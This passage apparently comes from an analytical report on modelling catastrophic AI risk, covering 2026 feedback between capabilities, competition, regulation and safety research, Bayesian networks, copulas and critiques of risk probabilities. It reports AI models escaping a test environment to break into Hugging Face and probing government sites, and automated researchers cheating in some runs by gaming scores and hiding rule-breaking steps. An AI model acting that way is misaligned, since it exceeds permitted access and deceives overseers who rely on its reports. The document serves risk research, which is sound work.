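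Gordon and Hayward applied their 1968 program to the future of transportation and to a decision the United States had already made, to deploy Minuteman nuclear missiles. They supplied the estimates themselves, and in the Minuteman case they already knew the outcome. These early demonstrations can show whether the program behaves sensibly, but not whether it predicts well. A better test, suggested by Salo and colleagues, is to go back to old studies and compare the stated influences with how often the events happened together. For a fair comparison with multiplication, the same experts would also have to estimate a chain of conditional probabilities for the same events.

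## Feedback between capabilities, economic pressure, regulation and safety research

Experts who fill in a cross-impact table for AI can now use events from 2026 as evidence of how four developments affect one another: the growth of AI capabilities, the economic pressure on companies to keep developing AI, regulation and other restraints, and safety research. The evidence is much better on the direction of these effects than on their size.

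### How AI speeds up AI research

AI systems that write code and run experiments help produce their successors, so growth in capabilities can cause more growth. This feedback raises the risk of catastrophe if safety research and regulation don't speed up too.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and the loss measures how badly a model then predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. All three work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

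These data show that progress sped up, but not that AI caused it. The commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data.

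METR has more direct evidence from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's 11-week investigation, which found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

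Anthropic's acceleration may have another explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing comment thread, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that progress at OpenAI also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length. AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic may have had the same one-time acceleration a year later. If so, the pace should stay at its new level instead of continuing to rise.

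Informed guesses about the size of this influence have varied widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR's central estimate is right, a cross-impact table built on that forecast would have greatly understated one of its most important entries.

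Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help researchers would need to double the overall pace of progress. Capabilities depend on the amount of computation used in training and on how efficiently it is used. If computation grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve two to three times as fast. Finding improvements takes both labor and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor. Doubling or tripling that rate would then take four to nine times as much labor.

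Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, which is a damping feedback. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace.

Whether the amplifying or the damping feedback is stronger depends on how large each gain in research speed is relative to the one before it. Suppose AI makes research 10 percent faster, and each gain leads to another half as large. The total gain is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which never exceeds 20 percent. If each gain is instead 1.1 times as large as the last, research keeps accelerating until something else stops it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

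### How competition affects caution

Better models also increase economic pressure. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that people used OpenAI's Astra model so heavily in September that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Demand this high gives rivals a strong reason to catch up.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) shows how such a race could make developers less careful. In its model, each team has a capability score and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity, from 0 for a team that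 doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's scores and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just under s − 0.2, which is also its expected payoff. If the other team holds back, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever s is greater than 0.2/e. When e is 1, the highest safety level that keeps the leader ahead is 0.2, which means an 80 percent risk of disaster. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead would reduce the risk to 60 percent.

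In the model, information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If two teams with an e of 1 are each equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1, the average risk is 50 percent when neither team knows either capability and 67 percent when both teams know both. This gives a reason to doubt proposals that AI companies should publish measurements of their progress. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and shared measurements could help real companies check whether their rivals are keeping an agreement.

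*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants play governments and AI companies. The facilitators often saw races create instability, and they saw players reach international agreements that proved fragile. Because the rules already put the players in competition, the sessions are better evidence of how people behave in a race than of how likely a race is.

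Real companies have been more willing to slow down than the model implies. OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026 without waiting for its rivals. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. Neither company stopped development altogether. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later raised the idea of a coordinated pause, which would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing. Siddiqui notes, however, that the companies may struggle to agree on one.

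### How incidents lead to restraint

More capable systems can do more damage when something goes wrong, and that damage can prompt restraint. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two developments that showed growing risk: this incident and early evidence that the unreleased Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

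OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's own rules already required it to pause development if a model reached the Critical level. Growth in capabilities can therefore trigger restraint directly, even before an accident.

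KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI later said the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks but had not met OpenAI's standard for avoiding unauthorized behavior.

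The federal government's response was weaker. On September 29, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. The accord followed a series of incidents at three of the companies but created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star (2026).

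In October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had sent legal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents. It was using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices.

These events support a negative link between fast growth and a lack of restraint, but they don't show a strong one. OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and the first covered only some of its training. The effect of an incident also depends on competition, since a company can pause for longer if its rivals do the same. A cross-impact table that includes only pairs of events would leave out this dependence.

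### When restraint moves the work elsewhere

Restraint in one place can increase activity in another. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. A company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This would deliberately create damping feedback, because a company whose capabilities grew faster would reach the limit sooner.

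Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but warns of this gap. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss alone would encourage companies to rely more on that method, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

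Customers can also switch to foreign models. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer's help. If American restrictions made domestic models more expensive or less capable, more customers might switch. But the companies in the report chose Chinese models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customize, so the report isn't evidence that safety rules caused the choice.

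In a cross-impact table, regulation may need at least two rows, one for limits that cover only one training method or country and one for broader limits. Narrow limits could slow the work they cover and speed up the rest. Broader limits would leave fewer alternatives but might be harder to agree on.

### How AI helps safety research

Capable AI can also reduce the risk by doing safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten problems in small models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them and building on one another's results. The best methods reduced all ten problems, and the improvement carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

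The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. On the seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. The comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas each winning AI method was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour.

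Even in this controlled setting, monitors caught agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others hid steps that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues chose problems with established tests partly because an automated researcher could be dangerous where people can't easily check its work.

AI models are much less reliable at deciding which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for random guessing. In a November rerun, two newer models scored close to chance and a third below it.

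AI helps most with safety problems that have measurable solutions. Much of capabilities research also has measurable results, so AI could speed it up more than it speeds up the hardest safety research. Even if both accelerated equally, governments would have less time to respond.

### Three risks from the same marginal probabilities

Suppose a catastrophe requires fast growth in capabilities, a lack of effective regulation, and safety research that lags behind, with invented marginal probabilities of 50, 64 and 50 percent. If the three were independent, the probability of all three would be 16 percent. Links between them could make it much higher or lower.

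In one version, fast growth weakens both regulation and safety research. It weakens regulation by raising economic pressure, which is high in 80 percent of futures with fast growth and 40 percent of those with slow growth. Effective regulation is absent 80 percent of the time when pressure is high and 40 percent of the time when it is low. The chance of no effective regulation is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 72 percent, with fast growth and 56 percent with slow growth. The average is still 64 percent. Safety research lags in 70 percent of futures with fast growth and 30 percent of those with slow growth.

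In another version, fast growth alarms people. Economic pressure is just as common, but governments overcome it more often. With fast growth, effective regulation is missing 40 percent of the time under high pressure and 20 percent under low pressure, or 36 percent overall. Alarm also brings money and talent into safety research, which then lags only 30 percent of the time. With slow growth, people see less need for regulation or safety research.

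The table also includes two mixed versions. In every row, regulation and safety research are independent once we know how fast capabilities are growing.

| Effect of fast growth | No effective regulation if growth is fast / slow | Safety research lags if growth is fast / slow | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% / 64% | 50% / 50% | 16% |
| Weakens both protections | 72% / 56% | 70% / 30% | 25.2% |
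| Strengthens both protections | 36% / 92% | 30% / 70% | 5.4% |
| Weakens regulation, strengthens safety research | 72% / 56% | 30% / 70% | 10.8% |
| Strengthens regulation, weakens safety research | 36% / 92% | 70% / 30% | 12.6% |

The highest risk is almost five times the lowest, although the three marginal probabilities are the same in every row. The chain rule gives the risk in each row, calculated as 0.50 × 0.72 × 0.70 in the second, but a forecaster still has to work out which row resembles the real world.

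The evidence from 2026 points in both directions. OpenAI's pauses suggest that fast growth can strengthen restraint, while the race model suggests that fast growth can weaken it. AI agents can improve some safety research, but they may improve capabilities more. In both mixed rows, the protective link happens to be stronger, so the risk is below 16 percent. If the harmful link were stronger, the risk would be above 16 percent.

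### Why feedback needs dates

The example includes only the effect of growth on the two protections. Regulation would also slow growth, and a chain of undated steps can't include both effects.

Giving the events dates solves this problem. Growth in 2027 affects regulation in 2028, which affects growth in 2029. These are separate events, and every influence runs forward in time, so the chain rule applies again. But a model with four developments and ten dates has 40 variables instead of four.

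Dates also make it possible to include delays. Here is a simple simulation that moves forward in steps of half a year:

- Capabilities grow by one point in the first half-year.
- AI speeds up research, so each half-year's growth is 1.3 times the previous one's.
- Growth of two points or more in a half-year alarms regulators. After a delay, they cut the growth that would otherwise have occurred in half.
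- Safety research advances steadily by two points every half-year. The world is in danger whenever capabilities are ahead of it.

| Half-year | Safety research | Growth, 6-month delay | Capabilities, 6-month delay | Growth, 2-year delay | Capabilities, 2-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
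| 5 | 10 | 1.4 | 7.6 | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 12 | 1.9 | 9.5 | 3.7 | 12.8 |
| 7 | 14 | 2.4 | 11.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 |
| 8 | 16 | 1.6 | 13.5 | 3.1 | 20.7 |
| 9 | 18 | 2.0 | 15.5 | 2.0 | 22.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 1.3 | 24.1 |

In both versions, growth first passes two points in the fourth half-year. With a six-month delay, regulators respond in the next half-year and capabilities never catch up with safety research. With a two-year delay, the same response comes too late to stop capabilities from moving ahead in the sixth half-year and staying ahead for three and a half years. The late response also lasts longer than necessary, because regulators are reacting to growth that has already slowed.

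Suppose each half-year of danger carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. Over the first six years, a delay of six months or a year produces no dangerous half-years and so no risk. A delay of 18 months produces three, for a risk of 14 percent, and a delay of two years produces seven, for a risk of 30 percent. If all four delays are equally likely, the overall risk is 11 percent. Regulation eventually arrives in all four cases, so an estimate based only on whether it arrives would miss the differences in risk between them.

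Amplifying feedback makes a delay of the same length more dangerous. If a company's progress has doubled in speed, each month of delay now allows as much progress as two months did before. If AI increased growth by 20 percent each half-year instead of 30, a two-year delay would leave capabilities ahead for only one year. The voluntary 2026 accord came two to three months after the Hugging Face break-in.

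A limit tied to a milestone in safety research would avoid the delay, because capabilities would stop at the limit until safety research reached the milestone, however fast they had been growing. In the simulation, capabilities could never move ahead of safety research. In practice, this requires a limit that covers every important way to improve a model, and a limit on pretraining loss doesn't cover them all.

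### Harms that build on one another

The catastrophe discussed so far is a single event that several failures make possible. Some researchers think that many smaller harms could also combine to cause a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one, in which a series of disruptions weakens society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

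Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis to trace how a disturbance spreads from one part of a system to another. For example, more government surveillance could provoke resistance, which leads to still more surveillance and gradually weakens democracy. In the paper's main scenario, set in 2040, AI has filled public debate with convincing fakes, made cyberattacks and biological weapons easier to develop, and eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

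The scenario includes a dependence that a chain about power-seeking AI would leave out. Suppose a major cyberattack has a 1 percent chance of causing collapse in a healthy society and a 20 percent chance in a badly weakened one. An analyst who used the first figure would greatly underestimate the danger in 2040 if the earlier harms had weakened society. But the scenario gives no evidence for either figure or for how likely society is to become that weak. Kasirzadeh leaves probabilistic interpretations of the risk to other work. Adding details can also make the story more vivid while making it less likely that all of it will happen.

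Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2025) offers a broader classification. Kilian defines a structural risk as one that comes from the way AI and society shape each other, and not just from a faulty system or a malicious user. It can begin with existing social conditions, such as competition that rewards hasty deployment, with properties of the AI systems themselves, or with harmful feedback between the two. These categories can help analysts choose the rows and columns of a cross-impact table, but not estimate the numbers in it. An analyst who looks only for harmful feedback will miss influences that could lower the risk.

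*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) treats AI risk as a polycrisis, a set of crises that make one another worse. The model has three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms will do much more damage together than separately, and the total will be enough for an existential catastrophe. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to deserve attention. He deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong, so he sets aside possibilities such as AI helping defenders more than attackers in cyberspace.

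Bales's argument is also conditional on three assumptions. No single actor dominates the world, AI agents don't pursue goals without limit, and change stays slow enough for people to understand and respond to. An overall probability would have to include the chance that these assumptions hold. If AI research keeps accelerating as Cotra fears, the third could fail within a year or two.

Even if Bales is right that the harms make one another worse, they could still be statistically independent. Suppose a large cyberattack and a pandemic each have a 10 percent chance of happening this decade, and neither makes the other more likely. Each would kill a million people on its own, but together they would kill 20 million, because the attack would shut down hospitals during the pandemic. The chance of both is 1 percent, the product of their separate chances, but the expected number of deaths is 380,000,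 compared with 200,000 if the deaths only added up.

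## Models of AI risk that include dependence, and how they can be tested

A forecaster who wants to include causes shared by several steps needs a model that records which developments affect which. Researchers have built a few such models for AI. Some contain much less dependence than their diagrams suggest, and nobody can check the models' final numbers against a record of past AI catastrophes.

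### How a Bayesian network works

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from the variables that directly affect it, known as its parents. Every variable has a table with its probability for each combination of its parents' values. The arrows cannot form a loop. To find the probability of a complete outcome, a computer takes one entry from each table and multiplies them:

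P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ given its parents) × P(x₂ given its parents) × … × P(xₙ given its parents)

This is the chain rule, except that each factor is conditional only on the variable's parents instead of on all earlier variables. This simplification is exact if the other earlier variables give no further information once the parents are known.

In the earlier example where alignment is either hard or easy, arrows would run from the difficulty of alignment to each of the four steps. The network needs nine numbers, which are the chance that alignment is hard and two probabilities for each step. It gives the correct risk of 20.6 percent. We can also use it to infer the difficulty of alignment from the steps. If the first step has happened, the chance that alignment is hard rises from 50 to 80 percent.

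An analyst who leaves out an arrow between two factors is assuming that neither directly affects the other. If the analyst drew the four steps without the difficulty of alignment, and with no arrows between them, the result would be the independent product of 6.25 percent.

### Pilditch's network

*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* (Pilditch, 2022) presents a network of 11 variables built for the Future Fund's contest on AI risk. Pilditch, an expert on reasoning under uncertainty but not on AI, arranges the variables like the evidence in a murder trial. For a catastrophe to happen, somebody must build the AI, and it must have a motive (misaligned goals), the means (enough power to cause a catastrophe) and the opportunity (a way around human control).

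| Variable | Parents | Probability for 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is feasible and affordable | none | 65% |
| A viable design exists | none | 65% |
| People can't recognize the AI's dangerous features | none | 50% |
| The world is vulnerable to a catastrophe caused by AI | none | 20% |
| Users don't understand the system they put the AI into | none | 40% |
| The AI has misaligned goals | design, users' understanding | 60% or 80% with a viable design, otherwise 0 |
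| It can get around human control | design, users' understanding | 60% or 80% with a viable design, otherwise 0 |
| It has enough power | design, vulnerability | about 100% with both, otherwise 0 |
| People have an incentive to build and use it | goals, control, power, whether people recognize them | 1% to 80% |
| Somebody builds it | feasibility, design, incentive | 95% with all three, 50% without the incentive, otherwise 0 |
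| Catastrophe | goals, control, power, building, incentive | 95% with all five, 10% without the incentive, otherwise 0 |

A full list of probabilities for 11 yes-or-no variables would have 2,047 independent entries. The network has 73, and 43 of them are zero.

For each year, Pilditch ran the network 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges around these values. The average risk was 1.68 percent by 2070 and 6.53 percent by 2100, with standard deviations of 1.25 and 4.32 percentage points. If AGI has been built by the date in question, the figures are 5.32 and 11.22 percent. Both sets of figures express the same estimate, since the network gives a 31.55 percent chance of AGI by 2070, and 1.68 divided by 31.55 is 5.3 percent.

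An amended version, posted under the name TD_Pilditch, reports only the figures that assume AGI. It keeps the same values but notes that some inputs, notably the feasibility of AGI, have probably risen since the original. Progress up to late 2026 makes AGI by 2070 look far more likely than 32 percent, so the figures that assume AGI are now more useful.

Pilditch remarks that Bates reached a very similar number, 1.6 percent, by a different method. The similarity is a coincidence, because Bates assumed that somebody has invented AGI. Bates's estimate is more comparable to Pilditch's 5.32 percent.

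The published tables make it possible to work out what dependence does to the estimate. This calculation uses the central value of each input:

| Calculation | Risk by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Multiply the marginal probabilities as if independent | 0.5% |
| Use the network as published | 1.6% |
| Keep the average incentive but stop it from responding to danger | 2.2% |
| Make feasibility and a viable design always occur together | 2.4% |

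The marginal probabilities in the first row are 44 percent for misaligned goals, 44 percent for getting around control, 13 percent for enough power and 32 percent for somebody building the AI. The last factor, 66 percent, is the chance of catastrophe if all four are true, averaged over cases where people have an incentive and cases where they don't.

Dependence therefore triples the estimate. Most of the increase comes from the viable design, a common cause that all four conditions require. If one of them is true, a viable design must exist, which makes the other three more likely. Changes in the incentive lower the risk from 2.2 to 1.6 percent, because the chance that people still want an AI falls from 80 to 1 percent when they can see that it is misaligned and uncontrollable.

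The last row shows that the network itself contains an independence assumption. Feasibility and design each have a probability of 65 percent and no arrow connects them, so the chance of both is only 42 percent. Carlsmith gives a single 65 percent to much the same claim, his first premise that advanced systems become possible and affordable to build. Better algorithms could easily provide a workable design and also make it cheaper to run, so feasibility and design are probably positively dependent.

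The difference between 1.68 percent and Carlsmith's 5.1 percent doesn't show that dependence lowers the risk, because the two estimates also use different inputs. Pilditch took a few numbers from Carlsmith but added many others, and describes several of them as placeholders for experts to replace. The result is especially sensitive to the assumed 20 percent chance that the world is vulnerable. If that chance were 60 percent and the arrows between variables stayed the same, the risk would be three times as high.

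The chain rule holds whatever the causes are, so multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities doesn't imply a single path of causes and effects, although Pilditch also argues that it does. Multiplying the conditional probabilities taken from the network, 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.68 × 0.69 × 0.40, also gives 1.6 percent. The advantage of the network is that the final 0.40 is calculated from simpler judgements about incentives, what people can see and whether they build the AI anyway, so nobody has to guess it directly.

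The network has no feedback over time. Its inputs change from year to year, but an accident in 2040 has no effect on incentives in 2041. As a future improvement, Pilditch suggests a dynamic Bayesian network, which has a copy of each variable for every date.

### The MTAIR model

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model. Users can enter their own probabilities for the six premises or select those of Carlsmith's reviewers. They can also give weight to broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe. The model has about 150 components, but its central calculation still multiplies six conditional probabilities.

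The model mainly adds uncertainty about those six inputs. It can replace each one with a range based on how much the reviewers disagreed, and it samples the ranges separately. The project's researchers acknowledge that the inputs are probably correlated, but the model doesn't include any correlation.

As the ranges around Carlsmith's numbers widen, the median result falls from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, while the average hardly changes. The researchers call the reduction in risk an illusion, as it was in Bates's simulation. The model leaves out correlation, so it can't show whether dependence between the inputs raises or lowers the estimate.

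A workshop on the model showed a practical reason to add more structure. To judge whether misaligned systems would do a trillion dollars of damage, participants had to average over very different worlds. In some, well-behaved AI systems were already helping with defense. In others, warning shots had provoked a strong response, or a single system had taken over without warning. The researchers have suggested replacing the yes-or-no premise about alignment with a scale of difficulty. Making the later premises depend on that scale would let forecasters judge each kind of world separately.

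### A survey that could not measure dependence

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) describe the future of AI along 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress, the intensity of competition and the strength of international governance. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions, which makes 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed people in AI companies, universities, government and online forums about AI safety, and received 79 responses on how likely the conditions were and 42 on how much impact they would have.

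Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate each condition independently, and then scored each pair by averaging the separate ratings. Nobody in the survey judged how one condition would affect another, although Koessler and Schuett describe the study as cross-impact analysis in a 2023 review of risk assessment methods.

An average of this kind contains no information about dependence. Respondents gave a likelihood of 45 percent to a sudden, fast takeoff, 42 percent to advanced AI arriving within 20 years, and 43 percent to it arriving after more than 40 years. The pair scores are therefore 43.5 percent for a fast takeoff with early arrival and 44 percent for one with late arrival. These scores would be the same even if a fast takeoff were much more likely with one arrival date than with the other.

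The scores are not joint probabilities either, since one pair scores 43.5 percent but includes a condition rated at 42 percent, and a pair can't be more likely than one of its conditions. The individual ratings also can't all be probabilities, because the three arrival dates exclude one another but their likelihoods add up to 151 percent.

Kilian and colleagues also found a strong negative correlation between the ratings for a fast takeoff and for arrival after more than 40 years. Ratings can correlate even if raters don't think one development influences the other. For example, someone who is generally worried about AI may give high ratings to both an arms race and weak governance. To measure dependence, the researchers would have had to ask how likely weak governance would be if there were an arms race.

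The study was meant to explore possible futures and doesn't estimate the probability of catastrophe, but it is still useful as a list of developments that a cross-impact table might include. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, name no other application of cross-impact analysis to catastrophic AI risk. They "encourage" companies to use the method, but they endorse the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their forecasts over several anonymous rounds, more strongly.

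### Copulas and bands

A copula describes how quantities move together, separately from how each one behaves alone. It is useful for things that vary in size, such as financial losses or delays. According to a result called Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution can be written as

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

Here F₁(x₁) is the probability that the first quantity is no greater than x₁, and the copula C combines these separate probabilities into a joint one. An analyst can change C to make the quantities more or less dependent without changing any quantity's marginal distribution.

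The choice of copula matters most for extreme events. Suppose two kinds of loss each have a 1 percent chance of being disastrous in a given year. If they are independent, both are disastrous in one year out of 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, a Gaussian copula, which is based on the normal distribution, raises this to about 13 years in 10,000. A t-copula with four degrees of freedom, which makes extremes more likely to coincide, raises it to about 29. An analyst would learn little from ordinary years about which copula to use.

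Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, applies these tools to a delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. The method compares the total risk with and without AI at each stage. Where there isn't enough data about AI, Perrier borrows a distribution from something similar, such as older warehouse robots, and adds a small chance of an extreme failure. This is sensible for a warehouse, but it is hard to think of anything similar enough to an AI takeover to supply a distribution.

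Touzet and colleagues recommend combining detailed scenarios with methods that account for dependence, such as Bayesian networks. They also warn that the arrows in a network are a strong assumption that analysts may struggle to validate. More complicated models don't remove this problem, because analysts still have to choose how extreme values are related in a copula, or which arrows to leave out of a network.

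Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors to place each likelihood within a broad band, because there is too little history to justify an exact number. Assessors also document their assumptions and trace how a harm could spread through connected systems. Bands make uncertainty visible, but dependence still matters when someone multiplies them. If three factors each have a tenfold range, their product could lie anywhere within a thousandfold range. The extremes of that range are much more plausible if all three estimates share the same error.

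Companies have little official guidance on choosing between these methods. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that existing standards for managing AI risk mainly address narrow systems and that scientific consensus has not kept up with the technology.

### One AI model playing five experts

In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview filled in the cross-impact table by playing the roles of five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts argued about each item and had to reach a consensus. They chose 15 factors with three possible states each, so a full table has 1,890 scores. At one minute per score, a human panel would need more than 31 hours.

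The simulated experts also gave each score a confidence level from 1 to 5. The simulation then covered 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps and ran 10,000 times. Each run used a slightly different table, in which scores varied more if the panel had little confidence in them. Because the simulation moves through time, one factor can affect another in 2030 and be affected in return in 2035.

The panel also added a rule that fast permitting helps the electricity grid grow, and helps more if public acceptance is high. A model of AI risk could handle the earlier shutdown example with a similar rule about a combination of factors.

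The study reports what share of the 10,000 runs ended in each state, with narrow confidence intervals. Those intervals measure only the random variation between runs. If Gemini overestimates how much government policy affects everything else, that error affects all 10,000 runs, and more runs would narrow the intervals without making the answer more accurate. The random changes to the scores don't solve this, because the simulation draws them separately and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

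Researchers could test a panel like this by having human experts fill in the same table without seeing the AI's scores, and repeating the exercise with models from different companies. The second test would be especially important for AI risk because it would show whether a conclusion depends on which model plays the experts.

### The case against using these probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these estimates is reliable enough for governments to act on. They reason that a government that restricts people's freedom must justify this to them, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

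Human extinction caused by AI has no good precedent, so forecasters can't reliably estimate its probability by counting how often similar things have happened, as car insurers do. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are weak evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also calculate the probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers, for example, can work out how often large asteroids strike from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

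That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more.

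This argument also applies to models that include dependence. Pilditch's network has 30 nonzero probabilities, and most of them are based on no more data than Carlsmith's six. If the inputs are guesses, the network's arrows ensure only that they are combined correctly.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record does not justify trusting a forecaster's guesses about very rare events, because nobody can measure skill at predicting them. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but says 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. It would take around a hundred million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better under a logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score,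 which uses squared errors.

Much of this difficulty comes from the design of the test. If both forecasters predicted the same events, roughly 100,000 events would be enough under either rule. If all the events also had true probabilities below 1 percent, roughly 1,000 would be enough. The cautious forecaster would expect ten of them to happen, and only about five would. Researchers could therefore detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, but only by scoring far more rare events than most tournaments include. Even then, skill at predicting rare events in other fields might not carry over to AI.

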